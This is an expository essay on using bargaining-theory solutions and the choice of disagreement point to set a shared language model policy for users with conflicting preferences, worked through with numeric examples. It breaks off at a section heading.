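# Choosing the Disagreement Point When Bargaining over AI Model Behavior

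## What it means to bargain over a model's behavior, and why a baseline is needed

In bargaining theory, the disagreement point lists the value each party gets if they reach no agreement. Economists measure each party's gain from a deal relative to this point. The idea is useful in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, because a single language model usually answers many people who want different things from it. One user wants blunt criticism of a short story, while another wants encouragement first. One wants a straight answer about drug doses, while another thinks the model should send people to a doctor. A company can tailor some of this behavior to each user, but someone has to choose any default that users share.

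One way to choose a model's behavior is to ask what its users would agree to in a fair bargain. Bargaining theory has several formulas for this. Most of them use each party's gains, so they need a baseline to measure from. For a buyer and a seller, the obvious baseline is no sale. The users of a language model have no obvious baseline, and the designer's choice of one can change the outcome considerably.

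### One policy, many users

Suppose there are n users. A policy π is the rule by which the model responds: for each prompt x it gives a probability π(y|x) to each response y. User i has a reward function r_i(x, y), a number for how much that user likes response y to prompt x. The value of a policy to user i is the expected reward,

V_i(π) = E[r_i(x, y)],

which averages over the prompts people send and the responses the policy gives. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, set the problem up this way, except that their "party" may also be a whole group of people with steady preferences. The output is one policy for everybody, so personalization is off the table by assumption.

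Nobody observes r_i directly. In the usual procedure, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, review, annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers fit a reward model to these marks, that is, a learned function that scores responses, and then train the policy to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

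Here π_ref is the reference policy, the model before this round of fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's. The second term therefore penalizes drift, and a large β makes the penalty weak.

Standard practice fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons together, which implicitly settles the annotators' disagreements. Halpern and colleagues explain that, given unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the fitted reward ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks a response higher the more likely a random annotator is to prefer it to a random rival. Zhong and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong. Half the population gives responses A, B and C the rewards 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 1/2 and 1. Pooled comparisons then split evenly on every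 pair, so a single reward model can't distinguish B, the compromise, from the two extremes. If the developer records who preferred what and fits a reward function for each half, a rule that considers both can choose B.

### The bargaining problem and four solutions

Every policy produces a list of values (V_1(π), …, V_n(π)). The feasible set S contains every list that some available policy produces. Its Pareto frontier consists of the outcomes at which no user can do better without another doing worse. The survey *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) gives convexity as a standard assumption about S, meaning that any mixture of two feasible outcomes is also feasible. Human negotiators may need to agree on a coin toss to achieve this, but a language model's policy is already random and V_i is an average, so S is convex without such an agreement.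 A cap on the divergence from the reference policy makes S smaller but leaves it convex.

The bargaining problem also needs a disagreement point d = (d_1, …, d_n). User i's gain from a policy is V_i(π) − d_i, and individual rationality requires that no user's gain be negative. If the baseline is a policy π_0, then d_i = V_i(π_0). The theory assumes that some feasible outcome is better than d for every user. A designer can't take this for granted, because if the baseline is already on the Pareto frontier, no policy can make every user better off.

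We also need b_i, the highest value user i could get from any feasible policy that leaves nobody below the disagreement point. Some versions of this definition allow other users to fall below that point. The table shows the four solutions, with the plain sum of rewards for contrast.

| Solution | Among feasible policies, maximize | Needs a common reward scale? | Needs a zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (V_1(π) − d_1) × … × (V_n(π) − d_n) | No | Yes |
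| Kalai–Smorodinsky | the smallest (V_i(π) − d_i) / (b_i − d_i) | No | Yes |
| Egalitarian | the smallest V_i(π) − d_i | Yes | Yes |
| Relative utilitarian | the sum of (V_i(π) − d_i) / (b_i − d_i) | No | Yes |
| Plain sum | the sum of V_i(π) | Yes | No |

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived the product from four requirements: the outcome should lie on the Pareto frontier, treat users in symmetric positions alike, not depend on the units of anyone's utility, and not change when unchosen options are removed. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived the second rule by replacing Nash's last requirement with a monotonicity condition: if new options favor one user and leave the others' best prospects unchanged, that user shouldn't end up worse off. The egalitarian rule satisfies a stronger condition, under which no user ever loses when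 the feasible set grows, but it treats one person's unit of reward as equal to another's.

The name "relative utilitarianism" covers two different baselines. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, rescale each person's utility to lie between 0 and 1 and then add up, which on the natural reading puts 0 at the person's worst alternative. Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, studies the same idea as a bargaining rule. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, puts 0 at the disagreement point and 1 at the best alternative, which is the version in the table. In that version, d_i affects the choice only through the weight 1/(b_i − d_i), since the d_i in the numerator just adds a constant. Each unit of a user's reward therefore counts for more when that user's baseline is closer to b_i.

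Peitler prefers the sum because of an argument about coin tosses. Suppose an arbitrator must give one indivisible item to one of two claimants. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both call for a fair toss, but under the standard axioms of rational choice, no one can strictly prefer a toss to both of its possible results. For a language model, the toss would be a policy of answering one user's way half the time and the other's way the rest. Many people find that fair. Peitler grants that a public toss may have value in itself, because people care how others make decisions about them, but argues that a theory of outcomes should set this aside. That seems right as far as the axioms go, though it's less clear that a designer should set it aside.

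### Rules that don't depend on scale

A utility function of the kind Nash used represents a person's preferences only up to a change of units and a shift. If u represents them, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. Kıbrıs illustrates this with a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over a tariff t between 0 and 1. The Union's payoff is 1 − t, the candidate's is t, and both get 0 if the talks fail. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all choose t = 1/2. Doubling the Union's payoffs changes nobody's preferences, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules still choose 1/2. But the egalitarian rule moves to 2/3, because equalizing the two payoffs now requires a higher tariff.

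Reward models have a version of this problem, even though fitting one to comparisons yields a scale. In the usual model, which the next part sets out, the gap between two responses' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that the user picks one over the other. A user who picks their favorite 95 percent of the time gets a gap of about 2.9, while one who picks it 73 percent of the time gets a gap of about 1. The first user may care three times as much, or the second may have been distracted. Comparisons alone can't separate the two explanations, so a rule that adds raw rewards or equalizes raw gains makes users' influence depend on how carefully they answered.

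The three scale-free rules are attractive because rescaling one user's rewards doesn't change which outcome they select. Multiplying all of that user's rewards by a multiplies every Nash product by a, and it leaves the fractions in the Kalai–Smorodinsky and relative utilitarian rules unchanged. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes bargaining theory as divided over what utilities mean. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions fit the view that utilities are meaningless numbers, while the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions fit the view that they have a concrete meaning, such as willingness to pay.

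Under scale invariance, re-expressing a user's utility as au + b doesn't change the outcome the rule picks, provided that the disagreement point is transformed in the same way. Adding 5 to all of a user's rewards but not to d_i therefore changes the bargaining problem. Nash removed the shift b by assigning zero utility to the outcome in which the two people don't cooperate. That outcome was easy to identify in his barter example, where Bill and Jack each keep their own belongings if they don't trade. The designer of a language model has to decide what should count as the outcome without an agreement.

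### The constant that comparisons can't reveal

One might hope that enough preference data would locate the zero. In the Bradley–Terry model, the usual account of how a reward turns into a choice, the probability that user i prefers response y to response y′ is

σ(r_i(x, y) − r_i(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Predicted choices depend only on the difference between a user's rewards for two responses to the same prompt. Adding any quantity c_i(x) to all of user i's rewards for prompt x therefore changes neither the predicted choices nor the training loss, so collecting more comparisons would not narrow down c_i(x). *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) makes the same observation about ordinary reward models, where the shift leaves every comparison within a prompt unchanged but can reorder responses to different prompts.

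These shifts affect the bargain only through one number per user. Averaging over prompts turns V_i(π) into V_i(π) + k_i, where k_i is the average of c_i(x) and is the same for every policy. User i therefore ranks policies exactly as before, but each policy's value has moved by k_i relative to any fixed number that the designer calls zero.

A trained reward model does output a definite score, and the offset in that score can carry some information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took responses to 378 prompts, with human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, and kept the 30 percent that a reward model scored highest. They then repeated the selection after subtracting, for each prompt, the average score of some separately generated reference responses. This can't change any ranking within a prompt, but it lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses for all six reward models in their main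 test, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The three models trained only on pairwise comparisons lost between 0.15 and 0.33. The offsets therefore contained information about which prompts had good responses. However, this result only concerns how offsets differ between prompts. A bargain needs the overall level of each user's scores, and the test can't measure that level because adding the same number to every score would not have changed the selection.

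Users could rate responses instead of comparing them, and ratings show how good a user finds each response, not just which one they prefer. When the two researchers trained reward models to match the average rating of each prompt's responses, selection improved. For the larger model, the gain was 0.118 points over one trained without that target. But the author of a rating form chooses the label for its zero. That zero would serve as a disagreement point only if "0 out of 4" meant the same thing to every user as getting no agreement, and there is little reason to expect that.

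In a manuscript first circulated in March 2024 and since revised, Zhong and colleagues write each party's reward as a linear function of known features plus a constant C_0, the same for everyone. They measure welfare as a product of values, which makes no sense if some of them are negative, so they set C_0 large enough to outweigh any negative score the linear part could reach. They note that C_0 cancels from every comparison, but concede that "different choices of C_0 may induce different welfare-maximizing policies". Their guarantees hold for whichever constant the designer has picked.

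Their welfare formulas contain no disagreement point, but the constant C_0 acts as one. Each user's value is C_0 + v_i, where v_i is the part without the constant. Maximizing the product of these values gives the Nash solution with every user's disagreement point d_i set to −C_0. Because −C_0 is lower than v_i for any response the model could give any user, individual rationality, which requires that no user end up below d_i, excludes nothing.

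A toy case with two responses shows how the choice of C_0 can change the outcome. Before the constant is added, the balanced response scores 0 for both users, and the lopsided one scores 2 for the first user and −1.5 for the second. With C_0 = 2.5, the products are 6.25 for the balanced response and 4.5 for the lopsided one, so the balanced response wins. With C_0 = 10, they are 100 and 102, so the lopsided response wins, even though neither user's answers have changed. The switch comes at C_0 = 6. If the policy may randomize, which Zhong and colleagues don't allow in this part of their analysis, the probability of the lopsided response that maximizes the product is C_0/12 until it reaches 1, which gives about 21 percent at the lower constant and 83 percent at the higher. In general, when C_0 is very large compared with the rewards, the product ranks policies almost exactly as the plain sum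 does. The rule then loses almost all of its concern for the worse-off user, which is much of the reason for choosing the Nash rule.

### What a policy baseline fixes

The constant does no harm if the baseline is something that the same reward function scores. Take any policy π_0 and let d_i = V_i(π_0). Then the gain is

(V_i(π) + k_i) − (V_i(π_0) + k_i) = V_i(π) − V_i(π_0),

and k_i has gone. It also drops out of b_i − d_i, so all four solutions are safe. The users needn't even share a baseline policy, as long as each d_i is the value of some policy to user i. In the toy case, count each user's gain from the response that user likes less. The first user gains 2p and the second 1.5(1 − p), where p is the share of lopsided answers. The product is largest at p = 1/2 for every C_0. By contrast, a rule that counts from "a reward of zero", or from any other number fixed in advance, inherits whatever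 offset the training run happened to leave behind.

Engineers already do something similar when they subtract a running mean from reward scores, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among its remedies for the weaknesses of Bradley–Terry reward models. But that mean is taken over a set of responses, which some policy produced. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the effect of subtracting a reference mean depended on which model had written the reference responses. Subtracting a mean therefore removes the arbitrary constant from the scores, but someone has to choose the reference policy.

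### A bargain that nobody attends

A designer estimates the users' reward functions, picks a rule and a baseline, and computes the policy without the users ever meeting. In the textbook model of bargaining, as Kıbrıs stresses, each negotiator can bring about the disagreement outcome alone by refusing to agree. A language model user who dislikes the policy can complain or switch to another product, but can't send everyone back to the baseline, because leaving changes only that user's situation.

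Kıbrıs writes that a bargaining rule can be read as a prediction of what real negotiators will do, which is how Nash meant it, or as a recommendation of the kind an arbitrator makes. Only the second reading fits bargaining over a model's behavior, and under it the disagreement point is a choice rather than a fact to look up. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), which treats groups of people who share one predictive model as bargainers, describes its baseline predictor as the outcome if the groups fail to cooperate. But the groups never had the chance to cooperate, and a researcher chose the baseline predictor. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) applies the Kalai–Smorodinsky formula to a lending decision with a bank, an applicant and a regulator, whose interests are also represented by code the researchers wrote. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, which translates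 game theory for people who train AI systems, calls the disagreement point a fallback that the designer "must specify and usually leaves implicit".

A designer who maximizes the sum of users' rewards doesn't need a disagreement point, but does need everyone's rewards on a common scale. Preference comparisons don't provide one, as the earlier example of the distracted user shows. A designer with independent grounds for comparing the users' scales can reasonably skip the disagreement point. Without such grounds, the designer needs one and has to defend it as fair, or at least workable, because nobody can walk out and so there is no actual breakdown of talks to base it on.

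There are four main candidates for the disagreement point. The first is the reference policy, which is the model before the fine-tuning. The training penalty already measures how far the model has moved from this policy, and direct preference optimization, a method without a separate reward model, already scores each response against it. The second is a uniform or random policy, which either chooses from a list of responses with equal probability or picks a user at random and gives the response that user would like best. The third is each user's worst outcome, which sets d_i to the lowest value that any feasible policy would give user i. The fourth is the status quo, which is what people have today, either the current model or no assistant at all.

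## How the choice of baseline changes the outcome

A small example shows how much can depend on the baseline. Suppose a model can respond to questions about drug doses in three ways. Response A is a full answer, response C is a refusal that refers the person to a doctor, and response D is garbled text, which nobody wants but the model could produce. Two users value the responses as follows.

| Response | User 1 | User 2 |
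|---|---|---|
| A: full answer | 10 | 0 |
| C: refusal with referral | 0 | 10 |
| D: garbled text | −10 | −2 |

User 1 wants the information and hates garbled text. User 2 wants the referral and finds garbled text only slightly worse than a full answer.

Let u1 and u2 be the two users' values under a policy. Moving probability from D to A helps both users, so policies on the Pareto frontier never produce D and only mix A and C. If p is the probability of A, then u1 = 10p and u2 = 10(1 − p), so the frontier is the line u1 + u2 = 10 and p alone describes any outcome on it.

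Each of the four candidate baselines gives a different disagreement point. The worst outcome for both users is D, which gives (−10, −2). A uniform policy produces each response a third of the time and gives (0, 2.67), though this depends on how many versions of each response are on the list. Suppose the reference policy produces 70 percent full answers, 20 percent referrals and 10 percent garbled text, while the status quo, the model people use today, answers 20 percent of the time and refers the rest. The reference policy then gives (6, 1.8), and the status quo gives (2, 8), which is already on the frontier.

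### The Nash solution

The Nash solution maximizes (u1 − d1)(u2 − d2). On the frontier u2 is 10 − u1, so the product is

(u1 − d1)(10 − u1 − d2).

Its derivative with respect to u1 is 10 + d1 − d2 − 2u1. Setting this to zero gives

u1 = (10 + d1 − d2) / 2.

If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 10, the solution is the nearer end of the frontier. All four baselines give values within this range. With the worst outcomes as the baseline, u1 is 1, so the model answers in full 10 percent of the time. The uniform policy gives 3.67, or 36.7 percent, and the reference policy gives 7.1, or 71 percent. Under the status quo, u1 stays at 2 because no change would make both users better off.

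User 1 gets so little from the worst-outcome baseline because user 1 values garbled text at −10. Measured from there, even a value of 1 is a gain of 11, which equals user 2's gain from −2 to 9. The reference policy has the opposite effect because it already answers most of the time. User 1 keeps that advantage, and the two users split the remaining gains.

Both users' gains are equal in every row because of how their rewards trade off in this example, not because the Nash rule compares them. *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution* (De Clippel, 2004) uses a lemma of Harsanyi's that the Nash solution has positive weights λ1 and λ2 for which it maximizes the weighted sum λ1u1 + λ2u2 over all feasible outcomes and makes the weighted gains λi(ui − di) equal. The weights come from the slope of the frontier. Here one more point for user 1 takes exactly one point from user 2, so the weights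 are equal and so are the gains. Doubling user 2's rewards would halve user 2's weight and leave p unchanged. The egalitarian rule agrees with the Nash rule in this example only because the rewards trade one for one.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule needs each user's best value, b1 and b2. *Maximin Relative Improvement* takes each group's best over all available predictors, whatever that would do to the other groups. On that reading both bests are 10, and the rule requires

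(u1 − d1) / (10 − d1) = (u2 − d2) / (10 − d2).

Together with u1 + u2 = 10, this gives

u1 = 10(10 − d2) / (20 − d1 − d2).

The worst-outcomes baseline now gives (3.75, 6.25), the uniform policy gives (4.23, 5.77), and the reference policy gives (6.72, 3.28). The status quo again gives (2, 8).

These results are closer together than the Nash results, except for the one from the status quo baseline. From the worst-outcome baseline, user 1 can gain up to 20 points and user 2 up to 12. Each gets 68.75 percent of their possible gain, which is 13.75 points for user 1 and 8.25 for user 2. The Nash rule gives each of them 11. Compared with the Nash rule, this partly compensates a user for a very low baseline and gives fewer points to a user who starts near the top.

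The alternative is to look for each user's best outcome only among policies that leave nobody below the disagreement point. With the uniform baseline, user 1 can then reach at most 7.33, because anything higher would put user 2 below 2.67. Both users have 7.33 points to gain, and the result is 36.7 percent full answers, the same as under the Nash rule. With the reference policy as the baseline, the result also matches the Nash rule, at 71 percent. With the worst-outcome baseline, the result doesn't change, because no policy can put anyone below their worst outcome. Naming "the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution" therefore doesn't fully specify which policy a designer's method picks.

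Under either definition, nobody ends up below the baseline as long as the baseline is itself an available policy. The proof in *Maximin Relative Improvement* is that staying at the baseline gives everyone a fraction of zero, so the policy that maximizes the smallest fraction can't give anyone a negative one.

### The relative utilitarian solution

The relative utilitarian rule maximizes the sum of the same fractions instead of the smallest one. Since each user's best reward is 10, user i's rewards get the weight 1/(10 − di). Because the frontier is straight, the rule selects one of its endpoints.

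With the worst outcomes as the baseline, the weights are 1/20 for user 1 and 1/12 for user 2, and the model always refers. It also always refers under the uniform baseline. With the reference policy as the baseline, the weights are 1/4 and 1/8.2, and the model always answers. User 2 then gets 0, down from 1.8 under the reference policy itself. With the status quo as the baseline, the model always refers, so user 1 drops from 2 to 0. The policy switches between these extremes where d1 = d2, so a tiny error in estimating either number could reverse it.

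It helps a little if the designer keeps these weights but rules out any policy that puts a user below the disagreement point. The reference policy baseline then gives 82 percent full answers, worth (8.2, 1.8). User 2 no longer loses, but user 1 gets the entire improvement. The status quo stays where it is. The uniform and worst-outcome baselines still lead to referrals every time, because user 1's value of 0 isn't below either baseline.

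Peitler enforces the floor by admitting only outcomes at or above the disagreement point and finding each user's best among those. This makes the uniform and reference baselines much less decisive in the example. Both users have the same number of points to gain, 7.33 under the uniform baseline and 2.2 under the reference policy, so their weights are equal and every admissible mixture of A and C ties. The tied mixtures range from 0 to 73.3 percent full answers under the uniform baseline and from 60 to 82 percent under the reference policy. Peitler's rule leaves the choice among tied outcomes to a secondary principle. Picking the middle of each range would give the Nash results, 36.7 and 71 percent.

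Peitler's main theorem shows that this is the only rule satisfying six conditions:

- Every selected outcome is on the Pareto frontier.
- Changing the units of a user's utility doesn't matter.
- If the feasible set treats the users symmetrically, so does the selected set.
- Removing options changes nothing, provided that some selected outcome survives and each user's best value stays the same.
- An outcome selected when lotteries are impossible stays selected when they become possible.
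- When lotteries are possible, any mixture of two selected outcomes is also selected.

The proof for two people starts by rescaling utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and each person's best is 1. The first case has five outcomes, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, x) and (x, 1), for some x between 0 and 1. Only the last two can be on the frontier, and symmetry requires the rule to select both. When lotteries are allowed, the rule still selects these two outcomes, along with every mixture of them, so it selects the whole line u1 + u2 = 1 + x. Any other rescaled problem fits inside one of these sets, with x chosen so that 1 + x is the largest sum of utilities the problem allows. After the options that the problem lacks are removed, the selected outcomes that remain are those with the largest sum, which are the ones the relative utilitarian rule selects.

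The Nash solution satisfies all of these conditions except the one about lotteries becoming possible. Peitler points out that this condition has no effect when every feasible set is convex, as is the case for a model that samples its responses. The condition would matter to a designer who wants the same rule to cover a model that must give one fixed response to each prompt.

### The results side by side

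Each cell shows the probability of a full answer, followed by the two users' values. The last two columns show results under the relative utilitarian rule, first without a floor and then in Peitler's version.

| Baseline | Disagreement point | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | No floor | Peitler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcomes | (−10, −2) | 10%: (1, 9) | 37.5%: (3.75, 6.25) | 0%: (0, 10) | 0%: (0, 10) |
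| Uniform policy | (0, 2.67) | 36.7%: (3.67, 6.33) | 42.3%: (4.23, 5.77) | 0%: (0, 10) | 0% to 73.3%, tied |
| Reference policy | (6, 1.8) | 71%: (7.1, 2.9) | 67.2%: (6.72, 3.28) | 100%: (10, 0) | 60% to 82%, tied |
| Status quo | (2, 8) | 20%: (2, 8) | 20%: (2, 8) | 0%: (0, 10) | 20%: (2, 8) |

In this example, the choice of baseline affects the share of full answers more than the choice between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules. Changing the baseline from the worst outcomes to the reference policy raises that share by 61 percentage points under the Nash rule and by about 30 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Switching between the rules changes it by 27.5 points with the worst-outcome baseline and by less than 6 with the others.

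When two people bargain from a fixed baseline, there is a limit to how far apart those two rules' outcomes can be. *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem* (Steinerberger, 2026) puts the disagreement point at (0, 0), scales each person's best possible payoff to 1, and looks for the problem on which two rules give the most distant outcomes. For Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky, the largest distance is about 0.372, where one rule picks (1/2, 1) and the other (2/3, 2/3). In the same units, their outcomes from the worst-outcome baseline are about 0.27 apart. The relative utilitarian rule can be about 0.707 away from either when the frontier is almost a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0) but one person has a tiny advantage. It gives that person everything, while the other two rules pick something close to (1/2, 1/2). This should concern a designer who estimates rewards from noisy data.

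Maximizing a weighted sum with weights fixed in advance doesn't depend on the baseline, but on a straight frontier it selects an endpoint unless the weights make every point tie, as equal weights do for mixtures of A and C in the example. Minimax regret also doesn't depend on the baseline. It minimizes the largest shortfall from any user's best outcome, which here means 50 percent full answers and a value of 5 for each user. User 1 would be worse off than under the reference policy, which already gives them 6.

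*Maximin Relative Improvement* found the same problem in real data. The researchers predicted the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from age alone, with the overall average income as the baseline prediction. Age had about ten times as much predictive value for the non-white workers as for the white workers. Minimax regret gave the non-white workers 82 percent of their possible improvement over the baseline but left the white workers well below it, at −74 percent. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gave each group 57 percent.

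### When one user's baseline rises

In the example, raising d1 by one point while holding d2 fixed raises user 1's Nash value by half a point and lowers user 2's by the same amount. Thomson studied such changes for a fixed feasible set in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987), and Bossert sets out the results in *Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (1994). Under the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions, a party whose own disagreement value rises never ends up worse off. This is reassuring if the baseline measures something users are entitled to, but it also gives each user a reason to overstate their own disagreement value.

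Thomson also considered a stronger requirement, that nobody else should gain from the change. With two parties this adds nothing, because one party can gain along the frontier only if the other loses. With three or more, the egalitarian solution meets the requirement but the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions do not.

The Nash solution fails in an example that leaves out response D and adds a third user with the same tastes as user 1. Users 1 and 3 both value a full answer at 10 and a referral at 0, and user 2 values them the other way round. If everyone's disagreement value is 0, the Nash rule maximizes p²(1 − p), so the model answers two thirds of the time and user 3 gets 6.67. If user 1's disagreement value rises to 5, perhaps because user 1 comes from a product that answered half the time, the Nash product becomes proportional to (p − 0.5)(1 − p)p, which is largest at p ≈ 0.789. User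 3's value then rises to 7.89, even though nothing about user 3 has changed.

The egalitarian solution avoids this only by an assumption that doesn't suit language models. Bossert assumes free disposal, meaning that if an outcome is feasible, so is any outcome in which someone gets less. The rule can then equalize gains at exactly 2.5 each, including for user 3. But a single policy can't give user 1 a full answer three quarters of the time and withhold the benefit from user 3, who likes the same answers. *Maximin Relative Improvement* notes that shared predictors typically lack free disposal too. If the designer instead makes the smallest gain as large as possible, the model answers 75 percent of the time and user 3 rises from 5 to 7.5. So under all of these rules, users with similar tastes are affected by one another's baselines, and a large group of like-minded users could benefit from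 a high baseline that only some of them have.

Bossert considers what happens when one party's disagreement value rises while another's falls. It seems fair that the remaining parties should neither gain more than the party whose value rose nor lose more than the party whose value fell. With at least three parties, the egalitarian solution is the only continuous, individually rational rule that meets this condition and never selects an outcome when another would make everyone better off. But the condition compares one party's gain with another's, so it needs a common reward scale.

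### Shifts that leave the Nash solution alone

Some changes to the baseline don't affect the outcome. In the two-user example, the Nash result depends only on d1 − d2, so adding the same amount to both disagreement values leaves it unchanged. Harsanyi's lemma generalizes this. Where the frontier is smooth, the Nash solution stays the same exactly when the new disagreement point is on the line through the old one and the solution, on the same side of the frontier. At a corner of the frontier, a whole wedge of disagreement points leads to the same outcome.

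The most useful case is a shift of the disagreement point toward the solution, which leaves the Nash outcome unchanged. De Clippel credits this condition to Peters and van Damme, who made it the main axiom of *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa Bargaining Solutions by Disagreement Point Axioms*. Suppose a designer starts from the reference policy, worth (6, 1.8), and trains halfway to the Nash outcome of (7.1, 2.9). The model is now worth (6.55, 2.35), and bargaining again from there gives the same outcome. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has the same property if both parties' best payoffs are fixed at 10, since the disagreement point, the solution and (10, 10) are on one line. If the rule counts only policies that leave nobody below the disagreement point, the best payoffs can change as the baseline moves, and the property does not hold in general.

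De Clippel proves that the Nash solution is the only one that satisfies both this condition and midpoint domination. Midpoint domination guarantees every user at least what they would get on average if a randomly picked user chose the policy but could not leave anyone below the disagreement point, a restricted form of random dictatorship. With the reference policy as the disagreement point, user 1 would choose (8.2, 1.8) and user 2 would choose (6, 4), and the average of the two is the Nash outcome.

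With the worst-outcome baseline, the guarantee fails badly. Each user would choose their favorite response, so the lottery would be worth 5 to each, but the Nash solution gives user 1 only 1. De Clippel's theorem excludes such cases by assuming that, anywhere above the disagreement point, one user can always gain if another gives something up. That assumption fails here because, once the model always answers in full, lowering user 2's payoff from 0 to −2 would do nothing for user 1. Designers who adopt the Nash rule because it is supposed to beat a random dictator should check that the assumption holds for their baseline.

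### One prompt at a time or all at once

The designer also has to decide what the users are bargaining over. Suppose two prompts are equally common. On the first, the model can give a response worth (10, 0) or one worth (0, 2). On the second, it can give one worth (2, 0) or one worth (0, 10). The baseline is a coin toss between the two responses to each prompt, with an expected value of (5, 1) on the first prompt and (1, 5) on the second.

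Suppose the designer works out a separate bargain for each prompt. On the first prompt, any departure from the coin toss helps one user and hurts the other, so individual rationality leaves the baseline in place. The same is true of the second prompt, so the users average (3, 3).

If the users bargain over both prompts together, the model can give user 1's favorite response on the first prompt and user 2's on the second. This outcome is worth (5, 5) on average and is the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky, egalitarian and relative utilitarian solution. Each user gives up a chance of winning 2 in exchange for a better chance of winning 10. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011) proves more generally that negotiators who settle several issues separately may not reach the Pareto frontier, because only a package deal lets them trade between issues.

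The loss comes from using different Harsanyi weights on different prompts. When the users bargain over the first prompt alone, one point of reward for user 2 counts as much as five for user 1. On the second prompt, one point for user 1 counts as much as five for user 2. A single bargain over the whole policy uses the same weights on every prompt, so it can't give up several points of user 1's reward to gain one for user 2 on one prompt, then make the reverse trade on another. Maximizing the product of the users' average rewards over all prompts keeps the weights the same automatically, whereas computing a Nash product separately for each prompt and then averaging the results doesn't, even though the two procedures look similar in code.

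One advantage of the separate bargains is that nobody loses on any prompt. In the package deal, user 2's value on the first prompt falls from 1 to 0. User 2 still gains overall if they send both prompts equally often, but if more than five sixths of their prompts are of the first kind, the package leaves them worse off than the coin toss. A designer who bargains over all prompts at once should therefore weight each user's rewards by how often that user sends each kind of prompt, because averages over everyone's traffic can hide such a loss.

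## Measuring gains from the reference policy

The reference policy is the easiest of the four candidate baselines to set up. The developer already has the model, can sample as many responses from it as needed, and can estimate its value to each user, d_i = V_i(π_ref). The reference policy is also a feasible outcome, because a developer who finds no acceptable bargain can keep the model without fine-tuning it.

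Developers already treat this model as the default in training. They either penalize drift from it or, as in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), maximize reward within a fixed distance of it. In both cases, departures from the reference must be justified by higher reward. Using V_i(π_ref) as the disagreement point requires that they leave no user worse off than under the reference.

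Individual rationality then means that fine-tuning leaves no user worse off on average across prompts, though a user may be worse off on some prompts. A developer can explain this promise to users and check it with the reward models used in training, but the promise is only as good as those models.

A mathematical argument also supports a baseline of this kind. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, study rules that combine different users' rewards for a response into one score. They show that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums plus a constant rank the responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits the comparison data. This rules out the Nash product and the smallest reward. But their proof covers only rules that score a response using just the rewards for that response. They point out that it does not apply to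 the Borda count, which also uses the rewards of rival responses. It also does not apply to a product of gains from the reference policy, because each gain subtracts the average reward of the responses the reference would have given. This subtraction cancels the constant that the comparison data leave unknown in each user's rewards. Subtracting the average reward under any other policy would cancel it too, so the argument supports policy baselines in general.

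### Which model is the reference?

Researchers use "reference" for several different models. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) use a model already trained on examples of good responses. Where no such model existed, they made one by fine-tuning an off-the-shelf model on the responses annotators preferred. Shirali and colleagues say the reference is often a pretrained language model. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes it as the base model from which the policy was fine-tuned, which could be almost any model. A company updating a product might also start from its previous release.

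The reference policy could be a raw pretrained model, an instruction-tuned checkpoint or the previous release, and these are very different baselines. A raw pretrained model continues text and often doesn't answer the question, so nearly any tuned policy is better for everyone and individual rationality excludes little. An instruction-tuned checkpoint is a much higher baseline. The previous release has usually been through a round of preference training, so it contains an earlier settlement between users. If people are still using it, it is the same as the status quo baseline.

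In the drug-dose example, the reference policy gave 70 percent full answers, 20 percent referrals and 10 percent garbled text, and the Nash solution was 71 percent full answers. Suppose that policy was the instruction-tuned checkpoint, and the raw model behind it gives 30 percent full answers, 10 percent referrals and 60 percent garbled text. The raw model is worth (−3, −0.2), and measuring gains from it lowers the Nash solution to 36 percent full answers. Measuring from the model people use today lowers it to 20 percent. Without more detail, the phrase "we measured gains from the reference policy" in a report could refer to any of these three models.

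Some training algorithms measure rewards relative to the latest version of the model instead of the reference policy. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, samples a group of responses to each prompt from that version, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that with large groups this amounts to measuring the new policy's expected reward relative to that of the version before the update. The reference policy enters only through the penalty. The subtraction is harmless when there is a single reward function. But if a designer computed each user's gain this way and required it to be nonnegative, any update that raised a user's expected reward would also raise the minimum for later updates, so they could not take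 that gain back.

### Win rate against the reference

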